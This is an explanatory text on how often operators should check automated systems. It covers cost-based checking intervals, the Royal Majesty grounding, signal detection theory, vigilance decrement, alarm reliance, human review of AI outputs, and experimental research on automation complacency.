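A threshold of 1 per cent is therefore right for A but far too high for C. An operator who applied it to C would check only every 100 hours. The single failure expected in 10,000 hours would last 50 hours on average, and the total cost would be 10,100 units instead of 2,000. No single threshold suits all three systems, even though the cost of a check and the cost of an hour of failure are the same across them.

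C is 100 times as reliable as A, but the operator should check it a tenth as often, not a hundredth. C's failures then last ten times as long as A's, and the average loss per failure is 1,000 units for C and 100 for A, even though the operator is checking both at the best possible rate. An operator who monitors a very reliable system well should therefore expect an occasional long failure with a large loss.

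The interval doesn't have to be exact. Checking twice or half as often as the rule recommends raises the total cost by only 25 per cent. The eight-hour schedule for C in the earlier example has a total cost of 2,050 units over 10,000 hours, which is 2.5 per cent above the minimum. Because the recommended interval depends on the square root of the failure rate, an operator who misjudges that rate by a factor of four gets the interval wrong by only a factor of two, which also raises the total cost by 25 per cent.

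Larger misjudgements add substantially to the cost, especially when the operator trusts an unreliable system too much. An operator who believes that C is as unreliable as A, and so checks it every hour, wastes 8,100 units over 10,000 hours. If the operator instead believes that A is as reliable as C, and checks it every ten hours, the waste is 81,000 units. Both mistakes multiply the cost by about five, but A's cost is higher to begin with.

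### Failures that someone has to catch in time

Some failures cause no harm at first, then cause all their harm at once. Suppose an automatic doser at a waterworks occasionally releases a single wrong dose of chlorine. The water stays in a holding tank for four hours before it reaches customers, so an operator who discovers the mistake in that time can prevent the harm by draining the tank.

Let D be the time available, here four hours, and L the loss if the operator misses the failure. If checks are more than D hours apart, one of them catches the failure only if it falls within D hours of the start, which has a probability of D/T. The cost per hour is then

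c/T + rL(1 − D/T)

which is the same as

rL + (c − rLD)/T

If rLD is greater than c, the amount in brackets is negative, and shortening the interval reduces the cost until T equals D. Checking more often catches no more failures, because checks every D hours already catch them all. If rLD is less than c, each check costs more than it saves, and the operator should never check.

A check can catch any failure that began in the D hours before it. The chance of such a failure is about rD, so the check saves rLD on average. As long as these D-hour periods don't overlap, each check saves the same amount, so if one is worth making, they all are.

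Suppose that a check of the doser costs 1 unit and a missed dose costs 5,000. Checking is worthwhile if the doser fails more often than once in 20,000 hours. If it fails once in 100 hours, the operator should check every four hours, and that schedule should stay the same if engineers make the doser 100 times as reliable, so that it fails once in 10,000 hours. If they make it 300 times as reliable, so that it fails once in 30,000 hours, the operator should stop checking altogether.

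Over a wide range of failure rates, the best interval between checks stays the same, but at the end of that range a small improvement in reliability makes it best not to check at all. Under the square-root rule, by contrast, each improvement in reliability lengthens the interval a little. An operator who keeps the same schedule after a system has become much more reliable may be acting out of habit, or that schedule may still be the best one.

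The *Royal Majesty* is more like the doser than like systems A, B and C. A wrong position did little harm in the open ocean, and the crew had more than 33 hours to discover it before the ship reached the shoals. If the GPS had failed an hour from the shoals, they would have had only that hour. Officers should therefore compare their sources of position more often near land, where they have less time to catch an error, even though the receiver is no more likely to fail there.

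A rough calculation suggests how strong the case for checking was. The grounding cost $7 million, while comparing the GPS with the Loran-C might take $10 worth of an officer's time. If officers have one hour to catch a failure, hourly comparisons are worthwhile when silent GPS failures happen more often than once in 700,000 hours, or 80 years of continuous sailing. That assumes every uncaught failure near land ends in a grounding. If only one in a hundred did, the limit would be once in 7,000 hours, or about ten months at sea. The officers could not have known the true failure rate, but even a very rough estimate would have been enough to show that hourly comparisons near the coast were worthwhile.

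### Dividing limited attention among several systems

Checking A, B and C at their best intervals takes a total of 1.42 checks per hour. An operator who has time for only half as many has to decide which systems to check less often.

An operator divides attention best when an extra minute would prevent the same amount of harm on every system. Otherwise, the operator could prevent more harm by moving a minute from one system to another. If c now stands for the time a check takes, an extra minute spent on a system checked at interval T prevents harm in proportion to rkT²/c. This amount is equal for all systems when the number of checks per hour on each is proportional to √(rk/c).

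An operator with half the time should keep the same proportions and double all three intervals, checking A every two hours, B every 6.3 hours and C every 20 hours. The harm from unnoticed failures doubles, but the operator still checks all three systems.

The square-root rule is a compromise between checking all systems equally and checking them in proportion to their failure rates, and it does better than either. If the operator divides the same number of checks equally among the three systems, the expected harm is 66 per cent higher, because A gets too few. If the operator divides them in proportion to the failure rates, so that A gets 100 times as many checks as C, the harm is also 66 per cent higher, because B and C get too few.

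Operators should make longer checks less often. If a check of C takes four times as long as a check of A or B, the operator should check C half as often as if all three checks took the same time. C will then still take up twice as much of the operator's time. Moray described a similar pattern among radar operators, whose eye movements he had recorded with a colleague. They seldom looked at a board of written information beside the radar picture. When they did, there was a 69 per cent chance that they would still be reading it a second later, compared with 49 per cent for the target on the radar screen. Moray thought the board held a lot of information and was hard to read.

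When failures have a deadline, the operator should save time in a different way. Each check of such a system prevents rLD units of harm and takes c minutes. The operator should rank the systems by rLD/c, check those at the top as often as their deadlines require, and work down the list until the time runs out, leaving the systems at the bottom unchecked.

The difference matters because operators tend to stop checking for rare failures whether or not they should. Moray warned that people may come to treat a very low probability as zero. He explained this using the psychology of learning, in which a habit that is never rewarded gradually dies out, as checking does when it never finds anything. Stopping the checks would be a serious mistake for a system like C, because an undiscovered failure goes on doing harm indefinitely. Moray suggested that a computer could record which displays an operator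 called up and remind the operator about any neglected for a long time.

Moray also reported how people cope when they have more to do than time allows. In an experiment by Tulga, participants served several queues of tasks that differed in value and length. When they had plenty of time, they picked tasks without a plan. As the load grew, they concentrated on the busiest queues and looked less far ahead. When the load became impossible, their performance fell, but they said the work felt easier, probably because they had lowered their standards. In another study, air traffic controllers saved time in a more orderly way by checking fewer facts about each aircraft as traffic increased, in effect reducing c so that they could keep looking at every aircraft.

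### Testing the assumptions

Both rules assume that the failure rate is constant and that the operator knows it, but neither assumption is likely to hold. A new version of the software may fail ten times as often in its first weeks, and the square-root rule then calls for about three times as many checks until the rate falls. The rate is especially hard to know for very reliable systems, because an operator may work with one for years without seeing it fail. A thousand hours without a failure is compatible with a rate of one failure in 1,000 hours or one in 100,000, and the best checking intervals for those two rates differ by a factor of ten.

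The answer also depends on the assumption that harm builds up at a steady rate. If a failure does more harm each hour than the hour before, as a widening leak does, a failure that lasts twice as long does more than twice the harm. When the hourly harm grows in proportion to the time since the failure began, the best interval between checks depends on the cube root of the failure rate instead of the square root. A system that is 100 times as reliable as another should then be checked more than a fifth as often, rather than a tenth as often.

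Real operators don't check at exact intervals either. If the checks come at random moments, a failure lasts for T hours on average instead of T/2, because more failures begin in the long gaps than in the short ones. To keep the total cost as low as possible, the operator then has to check about 40 per cent more often, and the total is still about 40 per cent higher. Irregular checks are even worse when there is a deadline, since some gaps will be longer than D however often the operator looks. For a doser that fails once in 1,000 hours, the total cost is four times as high with random checks as with regular ones, even at the best average rate of one check every 80 minutes. A timer that prompts regular checks might help more here than a more conscientious operator.

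An operator may also check the system and miss the failure. If the operator has a 50% chance of noticing it at each check, and missing it once doesn't make missing it again more likely, the square-root rule gives about 1.7 times as many checks. More checks of the same kind won't help if the operator would miss the failure every time, as when an officer on the *Royal Majesty* read the coordinates but not the small letters beside them.

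The rules treat failures of different systems as independent, but systems in real plants are connected. Suppose A, B and C all take their data from one sensor. An operator who checks A every hour will discover a broken sensor after half an hour on average and can then check B and C immediately, so the shared fault needs no extra routine checks. Moray pointed out that operators who understand how a plant works can avoid many checks this way. But a shared source can also hide a failure, as it did on the *Royal Majesty*.

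Finally, moving from one system to another takes time. Suppose that A, B and C are in a distant control room, and that walking there adds 3 units to the 1 unit for each check. If the operator makes a separate trip for every check, each one takes 4 units and all the intervals double. A good way to combine trips is to walk over every two hours to check A, and to check B on every second trip and C on every fifth. The total is then 4.85 units per hour, compared with 5.67 for separate trips. Operators who check a reliable system more often than its own failure rate justifies may therefore be acting sensibly, because they are already there to check another system.

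### One operator and several robots

The same problem arises when one operator looks after several robots that work alone for a while and then need help. If each robot needs 20 seconds of attention and can then work alone for 100 seconds, the operator can keep six robots busy, since six 20-second turns fill the two-minute cycle. If the operator also needs four seconds to decide which robot comes next and find it on the screen, the number falls to five.

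Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, studied how well people divide their attention among robots. Sixteen participants directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots through a building whose layout they did not know at first. They had eight minutes to collect up to 22 objects. Participants told each robot where to go, corrected its route if necessary, and helped it pick up an object by finding a named city on a map, a task that stood in for searching a camera image. On-screen messages warned them when a robot was idle or needed help. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

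The number of objects collected peaked with about six robots, while the number of robots lost rose steadily with team size. Scores were best with four to six robots and worse with two more. Operators could have left the extra two parked outside without penalty, but only three of the sixteen participants did.

The others sent in too many robots. With eight available, they sent an average of more than six into the building in the first minute, then spent the last minute hurrying robots out before they had collected anything. Neglecting a robot inside the building carried no penalty until the eight minutes were up, when the operator lost a full point for each robot still inside. When operators face such a penalty and have little time left, they do better to give up some robots completely than to spread their attention thinly over all of them.

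Crandall and colleagues then asked whether a computer could find a better division of attention. Their model has four parts: how a robot's situation changes while the operator is helping it, how it changes while the operator is busy elsewhere, how long the operator takes to choose the next robot, and which robot the operator chooses. They estimated all four from the experiment. They could then predict how the same team would have scored if the operator had chosen differently, by changing only the last part and rerunning the simulation. They kept the search manageable by looking for a simple list of priorities for each of the eight minutes, such as helping idle robots first.

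The method relies on the other three parts staying the same when the priorities change. This may not hold, because an operator who follows an unfamiliar list may take longer to find the next robot or give it worse instructions. Crandall and colleagues concluded that operators should use a computed schedule as a guide and be free to depart from it. Small changes in the task or its surroundings could make the model's predictions much less accurate, and the operator could see that something had changed.

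## Looking and still missing: signal detection and rare failures

Most of the rules for how often to check a system assume that an operator who looks at a failure notices it. In practice, an operator can look straight at a failed system and see nothing wrong. The chance of catching a failure is therefore the product of two other chances:

chance of detection = chance of looking in time × chance of recognising the failure when looking

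In the waterworks example, a wrong dose of chlorine stays in the holding tank for four hours. An operator who checks the doser every eight hours looks in time for half of the wrong doses. If they recognise 80 per cent of those, they catch 40 per cent overall. A colleague who checks every four hours looks in time for every wrong dose, but also catches only 40 per cent if they recognise 40 per cent of them. Because both operators miss 60 per cent, a count of missed doses would not show that the first needs a timer and the second needs a clearer display or better training.

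The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had an extreme form of the colleague's problem. They read the GPS coordinates every hour and did not notice the failure.

Operators can miss automation failures even when their eyes are in the right place. In a common laboratory task, people keep a moving target centred by hand while automation monitors a set of engine gauges elsewhere on the screen, and they often miss the automation's failures. To test whether this happens because people don't look at the gauges, Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) laid the gauges over the tracking display, so that anyone who was tracking also had the gauges in view. People still missed failures. In other experiments, some operators opened all the evidence they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

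### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, describes how people detect something from uncertain evidence. Each look gives the observer some evidence of trouble, such as a pump pressure slightly above normal. But a healthy pump sometimes gives a high reading, and a failing pump sometimes gives a normal one. The observer has to decide how much evidence is enough to report a failure, a threshold called the criterion. A report is a hit if the system has failed and a false alarm if it hasn't. Saying nothing is a miss if the system has failed and a correct rejection if it hasn't.

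Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how well the observer can tell a failed system from a working one. It is the distance between the average evidence from each, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the observer can only guess, and at 4 the two kinds of evidence hardly overlap. Researchers estimate it from the observer's record:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

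Suppose two inspectors each catch 60 per cent of failures. One raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal checks, which gives a d′ of 2.6. The other does so on 20 per cent, which gives a d′ of 1.1. The second inspector is much worse at telling failures from normal operation, but catches as many by reporting failures more readily. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, criticise attention research for often reporting only the detection rate, which cannot distinguish a change in sensitivity from a change in criterion.

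### The best criterion when failures are rare

Where should an observer set the criterion? Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula. If p is the probability that the system has failed at any given check, then the best criterion is

β* = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

Each cost is how much worse the error is than the right answer would have been. The observer should report a failure when the evidence is at least β* times as likely if the system has failed as if it is working. This threshold rises as failures become rarer and falls as the cost of a miss increases.

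Suppose the system has failed at 1 per cent of checks and d′ is 2. An observer who only wants to maximise correct answers treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, so β* is 99. If the evidence follows bell curves, the criterion lies d′/2 + ln(β*)/d′, or 3.3, standard deviations above the average for a working system. The average for a failed system is only 2, so this observer reports a failure only if it looks at least 1.3 standard deviations worse than a typical one, as about 10 per cent of failures do.

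The table shows what the same observer should do as misses become more serious. It covers 10,000 checks, and the system has failed in 100 of them.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best criterion (β*) | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 99 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 times | 9.9 | 44 | 158 | 22% |
| 99 times | 1 | 84 | 1,571 | 5% |

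An observer who weighs both errors equally misses 90 failures and is still right in 99.05 per cent of checks. Never reporting a failure would be right in 99 per cent, so the observer's reports add only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. When a miss counts as 99 times as bad as a false report, the best policy catches 84 failures, but only about one report in 20 is true. Anyone who saw only the false reports might think an observer following this policy was incompetent or too suspicious of the system.

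All three observers have the same sensitivity and know exactly how often the system fails, so none of them trusts it more than it deserves. A low detection rate alone therefore doesn't show overtrust.

Suppose that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but the operator wrongly believes that the system fails at 0.1 per cent of checks instead of 1 per cent. The operator's criterion rises from 1 to about 10, and they catch 44 failures instead of 84. This operator overtrusts the system but still catches four times as many failures as the observer who knows the true rate and wants only to be right.

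A researcher could use the false-alarm rate to locate this operator's criterion, but not to explain it. An observer who knows the true failure rate and thinks a miss is only ten times as bad as a false alarm would behave in almost the same way. To diagnose overtrust, the researcher also has to find out how often the operator expects failures, or at least make it unmistakable how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

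### Why people miss rare targets

Meyer and Kuchar review studies of factory inspection, dental X-rays and military target detection in which targets became rarer or the consequences of errors changed. People moved their criterion in the right direction, but not as far as the formula requires. Psychologists call this insufficient adjustment "sluggish beta".

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes how Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures for a target. When the share of pictures with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent. This effect worries people who run cancer screening and airport security, where targets are even rarer.

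*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which about half of the pictures contained a target against searches in which at most 30 per cent did, usually 2 to 5 per cent. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity didn't change reliably. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with enough data to use.

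The shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Operators of real systems seldom get feedback this quickly, so Caruso and colleagues suspect that laboratory studies with feedback overstate the problem. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even become more willing to report a category as it becomes rarer. But an operator who never learns of a missed failure also has no reason to look harder.

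Searchers can miss a rare target because their criterion is strict, but they may also miss it because they expect to find nothing and stop searching before their eyes reach it. Stopping early is a failure to look at the target rather than a failure to recognise it, although a supervisor would count looking and recognising as a single check.

One remedy is to plant targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered trials with known targets among the ordinary ones and told people afterwards whether they had been right. People then missed fewer of the rare targets. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the planted targets were of that kind. Eye tracking showed that the planted trials drew people's search towards the features of the practiced targets. People did not inspect more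 items or relax their criterion. An operator who trains on simulated pump failures may therefore get better at finding pump failures but improve little at finding other failures.

### The vigilance decrement

People also catch fewer targets the longer they watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed this in 1948 with a clock test. A pointer moved round a plain dial in regular steps, and observers had to report each occasional double step. Detection fell after about the first half hour, a pattern psychologists now call the vigilance decrement.

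*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since Mackworth's experiments. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect. This suggests that reminding operators to be more careful after they miss a failure is unlikely to help.

Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether observers become less able to see the signal (a loss of sensitivity) or less willing to report it (a stricter criterion). That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that the criterion had become stricter, while Jane Mackworth and a co-worker found a loss of sensitivity. Their tasks differed in pace. In the 1970s, Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a standard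 held in memory, a rule that fitted most of the results.

In one of his experiments, some people listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, so each burst contained all the information they needed. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than the usual one, so they had to remember how loud the usual one was. He presented the sounds either 15 or 30 times a minute. People in all four conditions became more reluctant to report a signal, but only those who had to remember the loudness at the faster rate became less sensitive.

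But when See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies in 1995, they found that sensitivity had fallen in the great majority, including many where Parasuraman's rule predicted no loss. The average effect size was 0.71, which is fairly large.

Part of that loss may come from the way researchers calculate d′. Suppose that an observer's true d′ stays at 3 throughout a watch, but their criterion becomes stricter, so their hit rate falls from 84 per cent in the first half to 69 per cent in the second. They see 50 normal events in each half and happen to raise no false alarms. The formula for d′ doesn't work with a rate of zero, so the researcher counts half a false alarm, or 1 per cent, for each period. The calculated d′ then falls from 3.3 to 2.8, even though the true d′ hasn't changed, because the measured false-alarm rate was already at its minimum and couldn't fall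 along with the hit rate.

Thomson and colleagues argued that this explains much of the apparent loss of sensitivity in modern experiments. They asked people to respond to the names of four-legged animals and included the names of other creatures as lures, which drew enough false alarms to measure. When they compared only responses to animals and lures, the criterion still became stricter during the session, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Fraulini and colleagues objected that the argument ignores large parts of the evidence, and Klein and Feltmate agree.

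An observer may also stop attending for a while. Suppose someone with a d′ of 2 catches 84 per cent of signals and raises false alarms on 16 per cent of normal events, then daydreams through half of the next hour. Both rates fall by half, to 42 and 8 per cent. The formula gives a d′ of 1.2 and a stricter criterion, although neither changed while the person was attending. One experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe used signals of several strengths to separate lapses from changes in sensitivity and criterion. The results gave strong evidence that sensitivity fell, the criterion became stricter and lapses became more common. But when other researchers applied the same method to a larger data set, they found lapses rather than a loss of sensitivity.

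The change in criterion is the best-supported part of the decrement, and it may be partly sensible. People often begin a watch expecting more signals than there are. As they learn how rare signals are, they report fewer and so catch fewer. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this account. On this view, an operator whose detection rate falls over the first hour may be correcting a mistaken belief about the system rather than growing careless.

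Most of these experiments used signals that vanish within moments. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when signals stay in view until someone responds. The vigilance decrement therefore matters more for a single wrong output that scrolls off a screen than for a pump that fails and stays failed, where the greater danger is that nobody checks it for a long time.

### An alarm and a person in series

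For most operators, an alarm evaluates the raw evidence first, and the operator then combines its output with what they can see for themselves. Meyer and Kuchar treat the alarm and the person as two detectors in series, each with its own sensitivity and criterion. The operator should use a lenient criterion when the alarm sounds and a strict one when it is silent.

An alarm with the same d′ of 2 can help the observer whose misses are weighted 99 times as heavily as false alarms. The alarm sounds for 84 per cent of failures and 16 per cent of normal checks. When it sounds, the chance of a failure rises from 1 to 5 per cent, and the observer's best criterion falls from 1 to 0.19. When it stays silent, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent and the best criterion rises to 5.3. With these criteria, the observer catches 97 per cent of the failures that set off the alarm but only 57 per cent of those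 that don't. Together, the observer and the alarm catch 90 per cent of failures, compared with 84 per cent for either alone, and falsely report 10 per cent of normal checks instead of 16.

So even an ideal operator who looks at every failure misses 43 per cent of those the alarm misses. Relying this much on the alarm's silence is optimal.

Meyer and Kuchar measure trust by comparing the gap between an operator's two criteria, on a logarithmic scale, with the ideal gap. They call it overtrust when the gap is larger than ideal. Strictly, this measures how much weight the operator gives to the alarm, which is closer to reliance than to trust as an attitude. If the gap in the example is twice the ideal size, the operator catches only 25 per cent of the failures that the alarm misses, instead of 57 per cent, but the overall detection rate falls only from 90 to 88 per cent. An investigator who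 looked only at the overall rate would hardly notice the overreliance, because it almost entirely affects the few failures that the alarm misses.

An alarm helps most when it is about as sensitive as the operator. If both have a d′ of 1, the best combination of the two reaches about 1.3. If the alarm has a d′ of 2 and the operator 1, the combination reaches only 2.06, so the operator adds almost nothing. When an operator gives too much weight to a poor alarm, the pair can do worse than the operator alone. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people usually gave good alarms too little weight and worthless ones too much.

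These calculations assume that the alarm and the operator make errors independently, but on the *Royal Majesty* both depended on the same GPS receiver.

### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is holding back when it is silent. Ideally, compliance depends only on how often alarms are true, and reliance only on how often silence means that nothing is wrong. False alarms should then reduce only compliance, making people slower to respond to alarms, while missed failures should reduce only reliance, making people check more during silence.

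In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in 40 of the 80 test trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew whether their alarm was perfect and, if it wasn't, which kind of error to expect.

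As predicted, students whose alarm sometimes missed failures watched the gauge themselves, and they wrongly accepted the alarm's silence in only 5 per cent of the failures it missed. When the alarm sounded, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as the group with the perfect alarm.

The false alarms harmed performance more. Students who had heard many of them took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, while the group without any alarm took 0.91 seconds to respond to the same failures. They also tracked the target much worse than the group with the perfect alarm, even while their own alarm was silent. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, but they apparently kept checking it. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, had used eye tracking in a similar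 task, and Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms there drew pilots' gaze towards the gauges.

Perhaps people notice false alarms more than missed failures, and so judge the whole system unreliable. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), made the two errors equally noticeable. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3. Before each grid, a red or green light indicated whether it contained one, and afterwards the students learned whether they had been right. The researchers measured compliance and reliance by how far each light moved a student's criterion from its position without lights.

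False alarms still weakened reliance. Students relied on the green lights when 95 per cent of the red lights were correct, but not at all when only 75 per cent were, although 90 per cent of the green lights were correct in both groups. The accuracy of the green lights had no measurable effect on how students responded to the red ones, but with only about 15 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. In every group, the students would have done better to follow the lights without looking at the digits.

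Targets were present in half of the trials in both experiments. With rare failures, false alarms are much harder to avoid, as the 5 per cent in the table shows. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites studies in which between 80 and 99 per cent of intensive care alarms were false or clinically insignificant. A nurse who responds slowly to such an alarm may have judged its reliability correctly. To get faster responses, a designer can make the alarm better at distinguishing real emergencies from false ones, or accept that it will miss some real ones.

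### Human oversight of AI as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to the task of reviewing an AI system's output. Flagging a wrong output is a hit, and flagging a correct one is a false alarm. A reviewer who constantly overrides the system may catch nearly every error and still make its decisions worse. Reviewers can also follow wrong advice, either because they have a strict criterion for flagging errors or because they can't tell that the advice is wrong, and these causes need different remedies.

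Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs. Suppose a bank's system rejects a loan applicant for living in a poor district. A reviewer who flags this scores a hit if the fairness standard forbids using the applicant's address, and a false alarm if it only requires equal treatment of people with the same predicted risk. The reviewer's sensitivity and criterion can't be measured until someone chooses between the standards. Once there is a standard, the task, the system and the reviewer can all affect both measures.

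Some problems are almost invisible in any single output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes people who correct individual outputs as they appear from people who watch how a system behaves over days or weeks. Watching for longer can help because, in signal detection theory, sensitivity (d′) grows with the square root of the number of independent cases averaged. If one decision gives a reviewer a d′ of only 0.2 for detecting that a system has become biased, the average of 100 independent decisions gives a d′ of 2.

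Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, counting the risks that human intervention introduces. Measuring this takes a lot of work. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes a choice between simple checklists that may not work and experiments that take a lot of resources.

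Experiments on rare errors need especially many trials. If a system is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, a reviewer has to judge 1,000 outputs to meet about ten errors. If the reviewer catches five of the ten, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent. Testers can plant more errors to get a better estimate, but reviewers who notice that errors have become common are likely to relax their criterion for reporting one, and will then catch a larger share than they would in their ordinary work.

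## Complacency: what the experiments found

Aviation has long used the word "complacent" for operators who miss a failure because they have stopped checking. The word entered research through incident reports. In 1976 NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes and near misses in confidence. Analysts sorted the reports into types, including complacency. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a loss of vigilance, based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This definition combines a feeling, a lapse of attention and a mistaken belief, none of which an analyst could observe directly by reading a pilot's account.

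Earl Wiener, a psychologist who studied cockpit automation, asked in the title of a 1981 talk whether "complacency" was a useful term for air safety. He described complacency as a state of mind with a "low index of suspicion". Later researchers focused more on what operators do. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), called overreliance on automation "misuse" and treated poor monitoring as one of its results.

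Most researchers now use the working definition of complacency from Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. It has three parts: an operator is monitoring an automated system, the operator monitors it less often than some standard or optimum requires, and the system's performance visibly suffers, usually because a failure goes unnoticed. The definition no longer refers to self-satisfaction and instead compares the operator's monitoring with a standard.

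The third part of the definition is a problem because it makes complacency depend on the outcome. An operator who almost never checks the system isn't complacent by this definition until something fails. Defining complacency only as checking less than the standard requires avoids this.

### The charge of folk psychology

Sidney Dekker, whose retelling of the *Royal Majesty*'s voyage defended its officers, attacked the concept of complacency more broadly with David Woods in 2002 and Erik Hollnagel in 2004. They called it a "folk model", an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of aviation safety, summarises their argument that a folk model replaces one big term with another instead of breaking it down into smaller parts, and so gives an illusion of understanding. For example, an investigator might say that the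 officers failed to compare their two receivers because they were complacent, when the only evidence of complacency is that they failed to compare them. Dekker and Hollnagel added that nobody can prove such an explanation wrong.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, mainly defending three related concepts: situation awareness (knowing what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation. They cited a large body of experiments to argue that researchers could measure these concepts through behaviour, bodily signals and questionnaires, and could distinguish them from good or bad performance.

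The reply to Dekker's charge of circularity works where researchers take separate measures of how often operators look and how many failures they catch. Complacency is then a testable claim, since an operator may look often and still miss a failure. But if a missed failure is the only evidence of complacency, complacency can't also explain the miss. Dekker's charge therefore applies to many accident reports and to some of the best-known experiments.

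### Three tasks at once

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the most influential of these experiments. Forty people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They manually kept a drifting target centred and managed the fuel in a set of tanks, while an automated system monitored a group of engine gauges and dealt with any malfunction it detected. The system missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

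The automation detected malfunctions at a constant rate for some participants, either 88 or 56 per cent. For the rest, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. People with constant automation caught 33 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while those with varying automation caught 82 per cent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

Average reliability can't easily explain such a large gap, because the varying automation averaged about 72 per cent, halfway between the two steady levels. Its users apparently did not settle into a routine, perhaps because they saw new evidence every ten minutes that the automation could get worse.

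The people with varying automation also made up for its lower reliability. Together, they and their automation caught about 95 per cent of all malfunctions. If the 33 per cent figure holds for the people whose automation was 88 per cent reliable, the combined figure for that group was 92 per cent. This doesn't justify making automation erratic, because the extra looks at the gauges had to take time from the other two tasks.

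Parasuraman and colleagues then removed those tasks. When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly every failure, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied.

People caught failures best when monitoring the gauges was their only task, which shows that they could read the gauges and stay alert for half an hour. If they had missed failures because they were bored or drowsy, they should have done worst when they had least to do. When they had three tasks, their attention had most likely gone to the other two. We would expect this, because looking at a gauge takes attention from other tasks, and someone with no other tasks gives up almost nothing by looking.

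Believing that the automation is reliable isn't enough to make people miss its failures. It was just as reliable when the gauges were the only task, so people had the same reasons to believe in it, yet they still caught its failures. A small effect of reliability would be hard to detect, though, when people catch nearly everything. Detections also don't directly show where participants' attention went, so that remained a guess, though a good one.

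### An earlier experiment without the effect

Four years earlier, two researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration had looked for complacency and failed to find it. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and a label beside each aircraft gave its altitude and speed. The students had to report any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which meant comparing labels constantly. They also had to report any label in which three Xs had replaced the altitude, which was easy to see.

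Half of the students had a computer aid that announced pairs of aircraft at the same altitude. Over the two hours, it announced 22 of the 24 pairs, missing one in the first half hour and one near the end. Thackray and Touchstone expected the students to rely on the aid and miss the pairs it missed, especially towards the end.

The aid missed two pairs for each of the 20 students who used it, and those students caught 35 of these 40 pairs. The students without the aid caught 36 of the same 40. All of the students' misses, in both groups, came in the last half hour. The two groups rated their effort and attentiveness about equally.

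The aid did slow students down the first time it missed a pair. Those who used it took 28 seconds on average to notice the pair, and those without an aid took 14. At the second miss, the times were 26 and 24 seconds, too close to tell apart. Each pair stayed at the same altitude for 90 seconds, so even slow students had time to catch it. If the pairs had lasted only 20 seconds, the experiment would probably have found evidence of complacency.

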